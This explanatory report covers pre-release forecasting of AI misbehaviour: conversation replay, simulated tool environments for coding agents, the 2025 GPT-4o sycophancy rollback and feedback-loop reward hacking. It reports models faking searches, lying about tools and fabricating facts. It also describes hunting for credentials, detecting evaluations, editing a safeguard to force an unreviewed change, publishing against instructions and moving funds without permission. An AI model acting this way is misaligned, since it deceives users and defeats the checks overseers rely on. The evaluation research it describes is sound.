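Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the forecast rates with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

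Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and benchmarks made of difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the benchmarks' six misses concerned extremist content, where the scores did not differ between models and so gave no direction.

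Predicting the actual rates was harder. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but some errors were far larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
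| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that release. This is encouraging, but it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period, and one case is weak evidence of how many others such a review would catch.

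For GPT-5.4, replay's average score was no better than that of a forecast that nothing would change from GPT-5.2, though replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay came closer in eight of those. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed.

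To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between those results and the live rates must come mainly from the replay's imperfect copy of the live product. If replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gave different results, the conversations themselves must be the cause, including the earlier replies by a different model. The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking.

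That comparison is rare direct evidence of how much changes in users' conversations distort a test, and the distortion was fairly modest. But the researchers measured the live rates only 7 to 21 days after release, and the two models were similar. Habits that take months to form, or new uses that a much more capable model makes possible, could cause larger errors.

The graders also judged only one reply per conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but counting faults in single replies can easily miss harm that builds up over many. A replay can also miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

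Outside researchers usually can't obtain recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of 2023 and 2024 chats with older OpenAI models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Old chats can therefore still be useful for testing ordinary conversation even when they are no longer reliable for predicting behaviour in newer uses.

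### Replaying an agent's work

A coding agent may read files, edit them and run programs hundreds of times in one task. If a new model takes different steps from the old one, the old model's log doesn't contain the results of those steps. Running the untested model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time of the task, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. They then showed a judge one real and one simulated record and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when it had all of them.

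OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. The monitor flagged a few problems more often for Astra, including searching for passwords and other credentials.

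Running both models on the same tasks cancels out simulation errors that affect them equally. But the two models responded to the simulation differently. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. The judge picked Astra's simulated records as real 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was realistic but not perfect.

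When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but does not rule it out. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and the same system card reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

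Anthropic has also replayed records from its coding agent, Claude Code, to test for destructive actions.

### The update that users liked

A live trial provides the user reactions that replay lacks, but the developer still has to measure the right ones. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

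OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests run before the model's release. Offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model because users had reacted positively.

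OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI initially attributed the model's sycophancy to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. This is the training route, since reactions to earlier answers helped shape the next model. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

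The A/B test then measured the update partly by the same kind of rating. If a model learns in training to earn approval by flattering people, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement. A larger trial would have measured that approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the tests did not measure a fault that was already there, and slow changes in users are unlikely to be the main reason the tests failed, because the problem was obvious within two days of the full release.

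OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes address the specific failure well, but someone has to suspect sycophancy before they can write a test for it. Replay could have shown a grader how the update answered thousands of ordinary messages, but only a grader that treated flattery as a fault would have objected. In the later replay study, replay underestimated emotional reliance, one of the categories closest to sycophancy, by a factor of three.

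### Loops within a single task

A model can also change its surroundings and then respond to the change before anyone retrains or replaces it. Pan and colleagues studied this in a 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote its earlier social-media posts to make them more engaging. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another, agents tried to work around errors they met while carrying out tasks. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account lacks the money might move funds from another account without permission.

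Pan and colleagues argue that static datasets miss the most harmful behaviour because they contain no feedback. A test limited to a single post captures only the first and mildest draft. They recommend tests with more rounds, more kinds of feedback and unusual events such as errors. Their experiments used simulated settings, so the results are better evidence that such loops can occur than of how often they do.

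The replay of Astra's coding tasks included a similar case. A user asked for an emergency change to a live service, using unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked the change, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. A test that ended when the safeguard blocked the first attempt would have recorded only that the safeguard worked. The replay also showed the workaround because Astra could edit a reconstructed copy of the code.

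Longer tasks leave more room for such loops. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use among the company's own staff revealed failures in a long-running model that existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. Some of its actions looked acceptable one at a time but led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. Staff use was therefore a kind of live trial that the company could watch closely and stop.

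The same model also changed a benchmark for others. While working on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it posted its method on the contest's public code page, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive records cited it. One of those records came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found and used the method while another company was testing Opus on the same contest.

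This is an example of the input route inside a test. Opus did nothing wrong, since building on other people's entries is normal in such a contest, but its result partly reflected what another model had published. If the evaluators had run the test before that post, Opus would have had different material. A benchmark that lets models read the live internet can therefore change even if its questions stay the same.

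### Do simulated users solve the problem?

Simulated users could supply the replies that a log lacks. Another language model could play Maria, respond to the new model's first answer and continue from there. The developer would then see whether the conversation ever reached the resignation letter.

But someone has to decide how the simulated Maria reacts. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should write such assumptions down as mathematical models. In these models, each person has an internal state, such as their interests or trust. The system's output changes that state, the state affects what the person does, and the person's behaviour becomes the system's next input. The paper criticizes training on a fixed dataset for leaving out this cycle, but notes that simulators often simplify it too. Most simulators of recommenders,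 for example, assume that creators never change what they make.

One of their examples shows how much the assumption matters. A viewer's watch time equals the quality of the video multiplied by the viewer's attention span, and

next attention span = 0.5 × current attention span + quality

If quality is always 1, attention settles at 2 and the viewer watches for 2 minutes. Suppose a new recommender halves the quality. Watch time first falls to 1 minute, then to 0.75 and 0.63, and eventually to 0.5, because worse videos also reduce the viewer's attention. A simulator with a fixed attention span would keep predicting 1 minute, twice the eventual figure. It would agree with an accurate simulator on the first video, so a developer could not tell the two apart with a one-step test.

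Simulated conversations can still be useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved when answering WildChat messages, and compared this ranking with published results from Petri, a tool that generates simulated conversations with several turns. The two rankings matched on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. However, Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may simply detect which models are better overall. This agreement also doesn't show that simulated users behave like real ones, or that either method can predict how often a problem will occur after release.

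A developer can check simulated users against real ones to some extent. The log contains Maria's actual response to the old model, so the developer can test whether a simulated Maria responds similarly. But that only validates the simulation for the kinds of answers the old model gave. If the new model is much more flattering or persuasive, the log may contain few examples of how people react to such answers. A small live trial can provide more, which the developer can use to correct the simulation before a wider release, but the trial can't show how people will behave after relying on the model for a year.
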